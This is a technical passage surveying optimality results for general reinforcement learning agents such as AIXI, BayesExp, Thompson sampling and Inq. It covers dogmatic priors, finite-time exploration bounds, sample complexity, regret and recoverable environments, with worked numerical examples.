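K again measures program length, here on U. A limit on compiler length would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since a lifetime of 1,000 steps requires 1,000 bits. The limit would do much less to exclude the dogmatic prior, because with ε = 0.001 the bad machine can run U's programs with only 10 extra bits. In the other direction, a simple policy such as "do nothing" adds little to the compiler's length.

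For a predictor, these 10 bits add at most about ten errors to the guarantee. For AIXI, they can enforce any computable policy that it expects to earn more than 0.001. Even 3 bits (ε = ⅛) are enough if it expects the policy to earn more than 0.125. Limiting compiler length therefore restricts how bad a policy the dogmatic prior can enforce, but does not remove the problem. Leike and Hutter add that such a limit just moves the choice to the reference machine U.

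Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by using the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The bad machine with the million coin flips can imitate the ordinary one by adding a single bit to the input, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one. Müller therefore considered a random walk that starts at one universal machine and uses random input bits to decide which machine it imitates next. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is.

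The walk has no stable distribution because it can get onto an endless series of machines and never return. Müller constructed this series so that each machine imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. He also argues that any other attempt would face a similar ambiguity, because one can always rename the objects that the strings describe. A stable distribution exists for some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

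Averaging over all universal machines does not help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that such averages produce exactly the same family of priors as single universal machines. This family includes the dogmatic priors, so averaging excludes them only if the machines have suitably chosen weights. Young sees this as a partial answer to the search for natural machines, since arbitrary weights cannot produce a set of machines with better properties.

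The reply still has some force, because Leike and Hutter prove that bad machines exist, not that a machine based on an ordinary programming language would be one. But a proof that AIXI does well on natural machines would need a property that separates them from the bad ones, and neither compiler length nor Müller's random walk provides it. Even with such a proof, Orseau's counterexample would remain, because it applies to every universal prior.

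### A dogmatic prior in BayesExp

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting, which makes an agent start exploiting while it still knows little and has to rely on its prior. They suggest adding exploration, as BayesExp does.

As an illustration, suppose BayesExp has a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.001 for a policy that earns 0.3 per step. In reality, deviating would earn 1 per step. Suppose also that a single deviation would show whether hell is real and that there is nothing else to learn. The agent gives hell a probability of 0.999, so the answer is worth

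0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) + 0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) ≈ 0.0014 + 0.0100 ≈ 0.011 bits.

Obedience doesn't change the agent's beliefs, so this number stays the same. BayesExp obeys until its exploration threshold falls below this number. If the threshold at step t is t^(−1/4), this takes about 59 million steps. The agent then deviates, receives a reward that is impossible in hell, and earns 1 per step from then on. AIXI with the same prior would have earned 0.3 per step forever.

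The length of the delay depends on both the prior and the thresholds:

| ε in the prior | Value of the answer | First exploration, threshold t^(−1/4) | First exploration, threshold 1/√t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | step 21 | step 5 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 bits | about step 59 million | about step 7,700 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00002 bits | about step 5 × 10¹⁸ | about step 2 billion |

With a discount factor of 0.9, both sequences of thresholds fall slowly enough for the BayesExp theorem to apply. No dogmatic prior of this kind can prevent exploration forever, but a small enough ε can delay it arbitrarily long.

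If there were another 20 bits to learn beyond the deviation, a 0.001 chance of reaching them would add 0.02 bits to the value of deviating. With the slower thresholds, the agent would deviate after about a million steps instead of 59 million. If the agent still had much to learn while obeying, BayesExp would start exploring earlier, but it might put off the deviation, since hell would probably end all further learning.

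The dogmatic prior also loosens the bound on BayesExp's total exploration. In the version from Leike's thesis, when ε is 0.001, the entropy rises by at most 0.011 bits and the weight of the true environment falls by at most a factor of 1,000. The bound therefore grows by at most a factor of roughly 1,000, and BayesExp remains weakly optimal.

### What counts as informative

The prior also determines what a knowledge-seeking agent finds worth exploring, because the agent calculates expected information gain from its own beliefs. The answer that is worth 0.011 bits to the dogmatic agent would be worth one bit to an agent that gave hell a probability of 1/2.

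A prior can also make noise look informative. Suppose each of ten pixels on a detuned television is set by a fair coin flip. An agent that is certain of this expects to learn nothing from the pixels. Another agent gives coin flips a weight of ½ and spreads the other ½ evenly over environments that each predict one of the 1,024 possible patterns. It expects to gain 5 bits of information by looking at them.

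KL-KSA's predictions still become accurate in the limit, by the theorem about untaken actions. Before then, the choice of prior can affect what the agent explores and in what order.

*AIXIjs* shows how large the effect can be in a simulation where KL-KSA explored a 10-by-10 grid containing one dispenser, a square that gave a large reward three-quarters of the time. When the agent knew the layout and was uncertain only about the dispenser's location, it visited an average of 77.2% of the reachable squares in 200 steps, over 50 runs. It had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser, so it wandered at random from then on. When it instead had separate beliefs about every square, it visited 98.8% of the same grid.

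## 2014–2025: What a guarantee in the limit says about finite time

BayesExp eventually overcomes a dogmatic prior, but weak asymptotic optimality allows this to take any finite amount of time because it is a condition on a limit. For any N, an agent can do anything for its first N steps, then start running BayesExp, and still be weakly asymptotically optimal.

### Why the first N steps don't matter

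The effect of the wasted steps on the average gap shrinks toward zero over time. If the gap is 1 throughout the first million steps, those steps add only 0.001 to the average over the first billion.

They cannot permanently spoil the agent's beliefs either. As *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains, a Bayesian agent's credence in a hypothesis goes to zero only if the hypothesis is false or started with no credence. This holds whatever policy produced the history, so the agent's beliefs after N steps can serve as the prior for starting again. Their entropy is also finite, because observations do not increase entropy on average. The BayesExp theorem requires nothing more of a prior, so it applies from step N + 1 onwards.

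Leike likewise notes that no finite number of steps matters for any version of asymptotic optimality, so the agent can be "arbitrarily lazy". He also notes that this conflicts with discounting, which gives more weight to the present than to the future. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gives about 90% of the weight to the next 22 steps, but the guarantee doesn't cover any particular 22 steps.

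### The exploration bound in numbers

The BayesExp proof does contain a finite-time bound. The expected number of steps spent exploring by time t is at most the prior's entropy times the horizon, divided by the true environment's prior weight and by the threshold. Suppose the prior's entropy is 10 bits, the true environment's weight is 2⁻²⁰, and the threshold is 0.1, which gives a horizon of 22 steps. The bound is then 10 × 22 × 2²⁰ / 0.1, or about 2.3 billion steps.

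No agent can spend more than t steps exploring by time t, so the bound rules out nothing until t passes 2.3 billion, which takes 73 years at one step per second. The bound limits exploration to a tenth of the agent's time only after 23 billion steps, and only if the threshold is still 0.1 then.

These inputs favor a small bound. A weight of 2⁻²⁰ corresponds to a program of roughly 20 bits, less than three characters of text. For a program of 100 bits, the bound would be about 10²⁴ times larger.

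A threshold of 0.1 bits is also too high to guarantee that the agent does well on its other steps. If the posterior weight of the true environment is still 2⁻²⁰, the threshold must fall to about 7 × 10⁻⁹ bits for the proof to guarantee that the Bayes-optimal policy is within 0.1 of the best value. The horizon is then 179 steps and the exploration bound is about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ steps, which would take almost 9,000 years at a million steps per second.

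This upper bound can be very loose. In the example of the button that never works, the prior had an entropy of 2 bits and gave the true environment a weight of ½. By step 18, the bound is 96 exploratory steps, and BayesExp has taken 7. After the long phase that starts at step 67,108,864, the bound is about 918,000, and BayesExp has taken 21. Part of the gap comes from assuming that the agent learns barely more than the threshold in each phase. More of it usually comes from the factor 1/w(μ), which covers the worst case, where nearly all the exploration the agent expects to do happens in the true environment.

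The calculation therefore doesn't show that BayesExp is slow. But the theorem gives no reason to think it is fast.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) applies the finite information budget to an agent that explores by letting a human mentor take over for an episode. It proves that the expected sum of the agent's squared exploration probabilities over infinitely many episodes is finite. This limits how many episodes can have a high probability of exploration, but again not when they occur.

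### The charge of excessive exploration

Leike and Hutter doubted that weak asymptotic optimality was a good criterion, partly because an agent can satisfy it by walking into a trap. They also objected that it requires too much exploration, since BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

In the button example, which is a mild case, BayesExp gives up 14 rewards in a row to test something it is almost certain will never work. It would run the same test if the button were more harmful.

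Some of this is unavoidable, since no asymptotically optimal agent can ever stop exploring. But BayesExp also explores things that cannot affect its reward, such as the colours of stones in a box. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) proposes a measure of exploration that, unlike information gain, accounts for the reward structure. This measure leads to a necessary and sufficient criterion for asymptotic optimality, so in principle an agent can be asymptotically optimal without learning the stones' colours.

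The delay is harder to remove. Cohen and colleagues describe an asymptotic guarantee as the typical way to express that a reinforcement learner will eventually perform well, so the problem is not unique to BayesExp. Leike writes in his thesis that finite guarantees would ideally be the goal, but that they are impossible in this setting without further assumptions. He ends his chapter on optimality with the open question of what a good criterion for general reinforcement learning would be.

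### Why no deadline covers every environment

Researchers use two main kinds of finite guarantee, one of which limits the number of mistakes an agent makes. A mistake is a step at which the agent's value falls short of the best by more than ε, and the agent's sample complexity is the number of such steps. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound guarantees that, whichever environment in the class is the true one, the agent makes at most C(ε, δ) mistakes with probability at least 1 − δ.

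For the class of all computable environments, no such number exists. For any agent and any N, there is an environment that gives a reward of 0 for the action the agent is more likely to take next and 1 for the other action, then gives 1 for every action after N steps. The agent earns at most ½ per step on average during the first N steps, when it could have earned 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected shortfall is at least 0.45 until the last 21 of those steps.

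This is the spiteful environment that defeats every computable policy, cut off after N steps. A program can store the agent's first N steps as a finite table, so the shortened environment is computable even when the agent is not, as with AIXI and BayesExp. It also contains no trap, since the agent can still do well after step N. But the table may require a very long program, so a universal prior may give the environment a tiny weight.

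BayesExp has no finite sample complexity even in some individual environments. For example, in the environment where the button never works, the agent keeps testing it forever.

In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) found that compactness is a key criterion for whether a class of environments allows a uniform bound. Roughly, a class is compact if, for any chosen tolerance, finitely many of its environments can stand in for all the others. They also showed that some non-compact classes have no finite bound.

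### Regret, heaven and hell

The other kind of guarantee counts lost reward. The regret of a policy π after m steps is

R(m) = (highest expected total reward of any policy over m steps) − (expected total reward of π over m steps).

Regret is undiscounted and compares rewards from the first step. It therefore includes the reward lost by walking through the wrong door, which the gap Δₜ does not include. Every agent's regret over m steps is at most m, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. Learning theorists usually ask for sublinear regret, meaning R(m)/m goes to zero.

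Two environments are enough to make this impossible. In the first, action α leads to hell, with a reward of 0 forever, and action β leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. An agent that starts with α has a regret of m in the first environment and zero in the second. Choosing by a fair coin flip gives an expected regret of m/2 in both, and any other odds increase the expected regret in one of them. Leike, who takes the example from Hutter, concludes that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable in this sense.

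The heaven-and-hell pair poses no difficulty for sample complexity, because the agent makes at most one mistake, at step 1, after which no policy could do better from where it is. The table environment has no trap, but it rules out any uniform bound on mistakes. Irreversible choices and the number of environments to learn about are therefore separate obstacles to a finite guarantee for all computable environments, and restricting the number of environments removes only the second.

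### A short list of candidates

In his thesis, Lattimore was optimistic that some form of learning is usually possible if the class of environments is not too large. A year later, Lattimore and Hutter gave a nearly complete answer for a class of K environments. The agent knows the K candidates but not which one is true. The candidates may behave randomly, depend on the whole history and contain traps. Discounting is geometric, and the user chooses the accuracy ε and the failure probability δ in advance.

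Their algorithm is a version of BayesExp that looks for disagreement between forecasts instead of information gain. It measures disagreement by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to any event. All K candidates start with equal weight, and each has a counter that starts at zero. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent repeats these steps:

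1. List the optimal policy for each remaining candidate, and add the Bayes-optimal policy.
2. For each policy on the list, compare every remaining candidate's forecast for the next d steps with that of the mixture, where d is an effective horizon. Find the largest disagreement.
3. If it exceeds ε/4, follow the policy that produced it for d steps. Add the square of each candidate's disagreement with the mixture to its counter, and remove every candidate whose counter has passed log(4K/δ²).
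4. Otherwise, follow the Bayes-optimal policy for one step and add the squares of the one-step disagreements.

The limit on the counters comes from a theorem about prediction. With high probability, the squared disagreements between the true environment and the mixture total at most log(4K/δ²) over the agent's lifetime, so the agent is unlikely ever to remove the true environment. Every exploration phase adds more than ε²/16 to at least one counter. With K counters, there can be at most about (16K/ε²) × log(4K/δ²) exploration phases.

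When the agent exploits, all remaining candidates nearly agree about every policy that might be optimal, so the Bayes-optimal policy is nearly optimal. As with the original BayesExp, the steps shortly before a likely exploration phase need a separate bound, and this part dominates the total:

steps with a shortfall above ε ≤ (416 × K × d / ε²) × log(4K/δ²),

with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten environments, a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the horizon d is 46 steps and the bound is about 185 million. A more careful choice of constants would roughly halve it.

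That is still a lot of mistakes for ten candidates, but anyone can calculate the bound before the agent starts, and it holds whichever candidate is true. No theorem about limits can provide such a bound. The bound does not give a time by which the mistakes will end, though, because two candidates may diverge only after a billion steps.

Lattimore and Hutter also show that no other algorithm could do much better on every such class. In their hard class, one action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 1 with a probability slightly above or below ½, and 0 otherwise. The K environments differ in when this probability crosses ½. The agent learns nothing about this from the safe action, so at each possible date of change it has to try the uncertain action about (1/ε²) × log(K/δ) times to find out whether the change has happened. If the uncertain action is the worse one until the change,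 every trial before the change is a mistake.

With ten environments, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 530 trials per date, ignoring constants. Lattimore and Hutter then modify the class so that each mistake affects a whole horizon. The resulting lower bound grows like the upper bound, apart from a factor of log(1/ε). An ordinary bandit problem with fixed payout probabilities is easier, because an agent that has tested a lever properly does not need to test it again.

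Easy classes also take much less time than the general bound suggests. Suppose the agent looks only one step ahead and has ten levers. One lever pays out with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.1, and each candidate environment has a different good lever. Lattimore and Hutter prove a separate bound for this case. It comes to about 1,900 mistakes for δ = 0.05, while the general bound with ε = 0.1 would allow 4 million.

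Lattimore and colleagues' earlier algorithm had a bound proportional to K × (log K)². It compared two environments at a time, using only their rewards. The 2014 version also uses observations and replaces (log K)² with log K. The factor K remains, so the result as it stands cannot extend to an infinite class. Lattimore and Hutter accepted that uniform bounds are impossible for countably infinite classes, but hoped for bounds that depend on the particular environment.

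### Environments that forgive mistakes

Limiting the number of candidates doesn't help with regret, as the heaven-and-hell pair shows, but assuming that the agent can recover does. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* uses such an assumption to connect optimality in the limit with regret, and Leike gives the full proof in his thesis.

Suppose one agent follows the best policy throughout, while another follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the best one. An environment is recoverable if the difference between the values they can expect from step t onward goes to zero as t grows.

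Whether an environment meets this condition depends on the discount. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives nothing, and walking from the bad room to the good one takes ten unrewarded steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, those ten steps reduce the value by 65% whenever the agent takes them, so the environment is not recoverable, even though the agent can always walk back. Under the discount e^(−√t)/√t, the effective horizon grows, and the loss from the same walk shrinks toward zero, from 39% at step 100 to 5% at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step one million, so the environment is recoverable.

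Leike's theorem states that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean in a recoverable environment has sublinear regret there if its discount function meets three conditions: every step has a positive weight, the weights never rise over time, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

Recoverability ensures that the agent's past mistakes leave it in nearly as good a position as any other policy would have reached. Optimality in mean ensures that it makes nearly the most of this position. Its expected discounted reward from step t onwards is therefore almost as high as that of any rival. The rest of the proof turns discounted rewards into plain totals. If no rival has a discounted advantage of ε or more after some step t₀, then

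R(m) ≤ t₀ + ε × (m − t₀ + 1) + H × (1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where H is the effective horizon for ε at step m. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 0.01 and t₀ equal to one million, the regret after a billion steps is at most about 11 million, or 1.1% of the most the agent could have lost.

The conditions on the discount are easy to break. If every even step has a weight of zero, an agent can pull a worthless lever at every even step and still be optimal under its discount. If that lever gives 0 and the other gives 1, the agent's regret after m steps is m/2. A horizon that grows in proportion to time also breaks the conditions, because the agent may repeatedly explore for a fixed fraction of the steps it has taken so far.

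Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret. Suppose one door gives a reward of 1 for ten steps and then 0 forever, and another gives 0 for ten steps and then 1 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first ten steps account for 65% of the total weight. The optimal policy therefore chooses the first door, and its regret after m steps is m − 20.

Sublinear regret is a much more tangible guarantee than a vanishing gap in value, because it counts all the reward that the agent has lost since the start. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues) presents it as one of its two main results. The result answers the objection about traps by excluding them, but it doesn't resolve the objection about time, because the theorem proves that t₀ exists but doesn't give its size, and R(m)/m can also go to zero after any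 finite delay.

The theorem does not apply to BayesExp either, since BayesExp is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean. The converse is false, since an agent that pulls a worthless lever only at time steps that are powers of two has sublinear regret but is not optimal in mean.

### When the same situation comes back

Much better finite bounds are available if the environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, prove nearly the best possible ones for an agent whose exploration depends on its own uncertainty. Their algorithm keeps a running estimate of the process and plans with a modified reward for each action in each state:

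(1 − P) × estimated reward + P × uncertainty.

The uncertainty measures how much the agent's remaining hypotheses differ in their predictions of the action's result. One option is the mutual information between the result and the unknown parameters, which, for a single observation, equals the expected information gain that KL-KSA maximises. P is the uncertainty divided by its maximum. In the simplest version, the uncertainty is one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, so after 100 trials P is a tenth of what it was after one. BayesExp switches between seeking knowledge and seeking reward, whereas EUBRL mixes the two in every plan and shifts towards reward as it learns.

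Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and γ the discount factor. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Ma and Lee's bound on the number of steps with a shortfall above ε is about

[SA / (ε²(1 − γ)) + S²A / (ε(1 − γ))] × log(1/δ),

leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 13 million steps. When ε is at most 1/S, the bound matches the known lower bound up to logarithms. Ma and Lee describe it as the first such result for discounted processes without a generative model, a simulator that would let the algorithm try any action in any state at will.

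The bound is manageable mainly because of the Markov assumption. There are 100⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁸⁰⁰, ways to connect 100 states by four deterministic actions each, so a bound proportional to the number of candidates would be too large to be useful. In a Markov decision process, though, the agent only has to learn about 400 combinations of state and action, and what it learns about one remains true whenever the same state returns. A general environment has no such repetition. One can describe the N-step table as a Markov decision process, but this takes at least one state for each step, so S and the bound both grow with N.

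Ma and Lee also prove a regret bound, but they define regret differently from Leike. They add up the shortfalls Δₜ at the states the agent reaches, judging the policy at each step as if the agent would keep it forever. In the heaven-and-hell pair, this sum stops growing after the first step. With the same 100 states, their bound implies an average shortfall of about 0.02 after 40 million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound doesn't require recoverability, but an agent that satisfies it can still end up in hell. *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (2024) makes a similar choice explicit with "residual regret", which leaves out losses the agent can no longer avoid, including future losses from past mistakes.

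Bounds on regret in the full sense require that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike cites one for processes with a finite diameter D, the number of steps it takes on average to get from one state to any other. This excludes heaven and hell, because the agent can't get from one to the other. With S states and A actions, the regret after t steps is at most about D × S × √(A × t). For a diameter of 20, 100 states and four actions, that is 4,000 × √t, which drops below the trivial bound of t after 16 million steps.

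The prior needs restricting too. Ma and Lee's Bayesian bounds cover priors under which uncertainty falls as one over the square root of the number of trials. These priors must also either be "weakly informative", so that the agent's forecasts stay close to the frequencies it has observed, or have a bias that separates cleanly from the estimation error. A dogmatic prior that keeps a 99.9% belief in hell because the agent never tests it falls outside this class.

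The forum post *Entropic Regret I* argues that considering every possible set of transitions on a fixed set of states is too coarse, because a universally intelligent agent should notice patterns and favour simple hypotheses. It adapts an earlier proof so that the regret bound depends on the entropy of the prior. In that proof, the agent must gain a minimum amount of information in any episode where it expects to lose reward, so its total loss is limited because there is only a finite amount to learn. BayesExp also has a finite amount to learn, but in a general environment a mistake that loses a lot of reward need not be informative.

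## 2016–2019: Thompson sampling and the first strongly optimal agent

BayesExp gets its guarantee by investigating everything, even stones whose colours never affect its reward. In 2016, *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* showed that an agent can be optimal in the limit without calculating how much it expects to learn.

### Acting on one guess at a time

Thompson sampling dates from 1933, when Thompson proposed it for bandit problems. A Bayes-optimal agent averages over all candidate environments. A Thompson-sampling agent picks one candidate at random and acts as if it were true. The version for general environments repeats two steps forever:

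1. Draw an environment ρ at random, with probability equal to its posterior weight.
2. Follow the best policy for ρ for Hₜ(εₜ) steps, the effective horizon for a threshold εₜ that falls towards zero.

Ortega and Braun had suggested Thompson sampling for general reinforcement learning in 2010, with a new draw at every step. Their convergence proof needed a finite class of environments and two strong technical assumptions. Under the 2016 theorem, the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero for any countable class, including random environments, so the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. Leike and colleagues point out that the theorem requires no assumption about the discount function, whereas BayesExp needs a horizon that grows more slowly than time.

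Drawing at random also protects the agent from a dogmatic prior. If the prior gives a weight of 0.001 to the environment where deviating earns 1 per step, a Thompson-sampling agent still draws that environment, and deviates, after 1,000 draws on average, or about 22,000 steps with a horizon of 22 steps.

### How bad guesses lose their weight

The reason this works is easiest to see without randomness in the environment. Whenever the agent makes a draw, each candidate falls into one of three groups:

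- Good candidates, whose best policies are also nearly optimal in the true environment μ.
- Candidates that are too optimistic, because they predict more reward than anyone can get in μ.
- Candidates that are too pessimistic, because they predict less than the best policy for μ would earn.

If the agent draws an optimistic candidate, it earns less than predicted, which counts against that candidate. A pessimistic candidate is harder to find evidence against, because its predictions may be accurate for its own best policy, so following that policy may teach the agent nothing. But when the agent draws a good candidate, it earns more than the pessimistic one predicted. Such draws keep happening because the true environment is itself a good candidate and its weight does not vanish. Over time, the optimistic and pessimistic candidates lose their weight.

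In a random environment, a disappointing reward may just be bad luck, so the proof uses on-policy convergence instead: the agent's forecasts for its own behaviour become accurate. Because the agent chooses its policy at random from the best policies for each candidate environment, these forecasts can't be accurate overall if they are badly wrong about a policy it has a good chance of choosing.

For example, suppose every candidate that still matters has a weight of at least 0.1. One horizon can overlap two draws, so the agent follows a given candidate's policy throughout with probability at least 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The forecast error for that policy is then at most about 100 times the error for the lottery, which goes to zero. The candidates that matter therefore eventually assign nearly the same values as μ to each other's best policies, so whichever candidate the agent draws, that candidate's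 best policy is nearly optimal in μ.

### A mistake the agent is committed to

The Thompson sampling agent is not strongly optimal. Suppose staying in a hall gives a reward of ½ per step, and a treasure room lies two unrewarded steps away. In environment νₖ, the room opens after step k and gives a reward of 1 per step, while in ν∞ it never opens.

If the true environment is ν∞, the agent always gives some weight to the possibility that a room has opened since its last visit. It will eventually draw one of these possibilities and set out for the room. Halfway there, with a discount factor of 0.9, turning back is worth 0.45 and going on is worth at most 0.405. The agent goes on because it follows each draw for a whole horizon, so its shortfall at that point is at least 0.045. With probability 1, this happens infinitely often.

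These visits can be extremely rare. If ν∞ has a prior weight of ½ and νₖ has 2^−(k+1), a failed visit at step 20 leaves the remaining candidates with a total weight of about one in a million. The next visit then comes after roughly a million draws, or more than 20 million steps. So the example doesn't rule out weak optimality, which *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* leaves open.

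Before the draw, the agent is unlikely to set out, so its shortfall in the hall is tiny. The damage comes from committing to the environment it draws, so Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter expected that drawing a new one at every step would give strong optimality, under strong assumptions about the discount. In 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still recommended Thompson sampling as a remedy for AIXI's failure to converge to optimal behaviour, although the 2016 theorem gives convergence only in mean.

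### Good in the limit, poor on average

Thompson sampling can do much worse than a Bayes-optimal agent at maximizing expected discounted reward. For example, suppose a bandit has 1,001 levers, where the first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others always gives 1, and the rest give 0. If the other 1,000 levers are equally likely to be the best one and the discount factor is 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever forever. Trying another lever would almost certainly lose it 0.99, for a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining 0.01 per step.

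The Thompson-sampling agent never pulls the first lever, because in every candidate some other lever is better. If it makes a new draw after each pull, it tries about 500 levers before it finds the right one. Over 1,000 steps it loses about 500 in reward, while the Bayes-optimal agent loses 10. If it keeps each draw for 22 steps, it tries only about 45 levers in those 1,000 steps and usually earns nothing.

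Without discounting, the search would eventually be worthwhile. The Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.01 per step forever, so after 50,000 steps its total loss matches the 500 lost by searching. But an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gives those later steps almost no weight.

The prior can also make Thompson sampling almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agent. If the class contains the mixture ξ itself, as some classes used for AIXI do, a prior can give ξ a weight close to 1, and Thompson sampling then draws ξ nearly every time. It can therefore come arbitrarily close to the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence.

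### What Thompson sampling never looks at

A Thompson-sampling agent tries only policies that would be best in some candidate environment. It ignores the coloured stones and may never learn what other useless actions do. Leike and colleagues consider this an advantage. They think a reward-seeking agent doesn't need to learn the consequences of every action, since that would include parts of the environment it already knows to have low reward.

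The same habit can make the agent miss useful information. Suppose exactly one of 100 levers gives a reward, and a sign on the wall names it. Reading the sign takes one unrewarded step. In each environment the agent might draw, the best policy is to pull the winning lever immediately, so the agent never reads the sign. If it spends 22 steps on each draw, it wastes about 1,100 steps on average. A knowledge-seeking agent reads the sign first, because the sign gives 6.6 bits of information and pulling a lever gives only 0.08. A Bayes-optimal agent would read it too.

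Leike and colleagues credit Lattimore and Szepesvári with pointing out this flaw for a class of bandit problems where the most efficient way to explore is to take clearly suboptimal actions. The flaw does not appear in ordinary bandits or small Markov decision processes, which may be why theorists had overlooked it. It slows Thompson sampling but does not affect the theorem, because the agent in the example still finds the lever.

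### Optimism as another route

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) studies an agent that picks the candidate environment with the highest achievable reward and follows the best policy for it until an observation rules that environment out. If no observation ever does, the agent receives the reward it expected, which is at least as much as the true environment allows. In a finite class of deterministic environments, the agent therefore becomes exactly optimal after finitely many steps. With ten candidates and a discount factor of 0.9, it falls short of the optimal value by more than 0.1 on at most about 230 steps.

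The result is weaker in random environments because observations rarely rule out a candidate. The agent instead drops a candidate once the probability it gives the history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability any candidate gives. This rule may drop the true environment by chance, so convergence is not certain. With ten candidates and z = 0.001, Sunehag and Hutter guarantee convergence to within any chosen tolerance with probability at least 0.991.

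They extend the result to compact classes, but simple optimism fails in larger ones. In the treasure-room example, there is always some νₖ with an open room that the agent has not yet refuted, so the optimistic agent would keep walking there forever, even in ν∞, and never collect the ½ it could get by staying. However, Leike and colleagues list a later version of optimism, published by the same two researchers in 2015, among the routes to asymptotic optimality.

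### Expeditions of every length

In 2016 it was still unknown whether any agent could be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that one could, with an agent called Inq, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq normally takes the Bayes-optimal action, but at every step it may go on an exploratory "expedition" instead.

An m-step expedition is a plan for the next m steps, chosen to give the highest expected information gain. Inq considers expeditions of every length. It also considers those it could have begun earlier: at any moment, there is an m-step expedition that starts now, another that started one step ago, and so on back to m − 1 steps ago. Each of these recommends an action. If an expedition started k steps ago, Inq takes the action it recommends with probability

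ρ(m, k) = min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × V_info }.

Here V_info is the information the whole expedition was expected to provide when it started, and η is a positive constant that sets how strongly Inq responds to information. Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action with the remaining probability.

The first term in the formula is a cap, which keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1:

| Length m | Cap for each expedition | Possible starting times | Cap for all of them together |
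|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 3 | 1/12 |
| 22 | 1/11,132 | 22 | 1/506 |

The last column is 1/(m(m + 1)), and these numbers add up to exactly 1 over all lengths.

Inq chooses at random at every step, so to complete an expedition of length m, it has to choose that expedition m times in a row. The formula includes expeditions that have already started because Inq would otherwise have no assured chance of finishing a long one. Even so, the chance of completing a 22-step expedition at its cap is only about 1 in 10⁸⁹, unless other expeditions or the Bayes-optimal policy happen to recommend the same actions.

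### What randomness adds

Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 impossibility proof covers only deterministic agents. When such an agent starts a run of three unrewarded "downs", the whole run immediately counts against its policy's value. A randomized agent might instead play down with probability 0.01 at each step, independently, and otherwise play "up" for a reward of ½. Its shortfall is only 0.005 at every step, even in the middle of a run, because it will probably play up next. Yet it still plays three downs in a row about once in a million attempts.

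In the treasure-room example, Inq also turns back halfway with high probability once it expects to learn little. It avoids the 0.045 shortfalls that recur forever under Thompson sampling.

For an agent that explores at random to be strongly optimal, its exploration probability must go to zero, but not too soon. The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* explores at a fixed rate, which is enough for strong optimality up to a tolerance ε but cannot remove the tolerance. For example, if one lever gives 1 and another gives nothing, an agent that pulls the worthless lever 1% of the time has a shortfall of 0.01 forever.

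Lowering the exploration rate on a fixed schedule creates a different problem. Suppose waiting gives a reward of ½, and pressing a button gives 1 at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, but 0 at all other steps. The agent gives this environment a weight of 0.1 and otherwise believes that the button never works, so a Bayes-optimal agent would not press. If the agent instead explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores infinitely often, but the probabilities at the steps when the button works add up to only 1/1,000 + 1/2,000 + 1/4,000 + … = 0.002. With probability at least 99.8%, the agent never presses at any of those steps and never learns that the button works.

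Inq expects to gain 0.469 bits by pressing at any of those steps. With η = 1, it presses with probability at least 0.469, however late the step is. It needs about two such steps on average to learn the truth. Information gain therefore keeps Inq's exploration probability up until the agent has learned what it needs to know, and lets it fall afterwards.

### Why Inq is strongly optimal

The proof uses the same finite information budget, Ent(w), as the one for KL-KSA. Take the m-step expedition that starts at step t, and write ρ for its probability ρ(m, 0). Inq completes this expedition with probability at least ρᵐ, because its probability stays the same throughout. Inq's expected information gain over the next m steps is therefore at least ρᵐ × V_info. By definition, ρ is at most η × V_info, so

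ρ^(m+1) ≤ η × ρᵐ × V_info ≤ η × (expected information gain over the next m steps).

Now add this up over every m-th step. The m-step periods do not overlap, so their information gains add up to at most Ent(w). There are m ways to choose the first step, which together cover all steps. The expectations so far come from the mixture ξ, and dividing by the prior weight w(μ) turns them into a bound for the true environment:

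expected sum of ρ^(m+1) over all steps ≤ m·η·Ent(w)/w(μ).

The right-hand side is finite, so with probability 1 the terms go to zero, and so does ρ. This holds for every length m.

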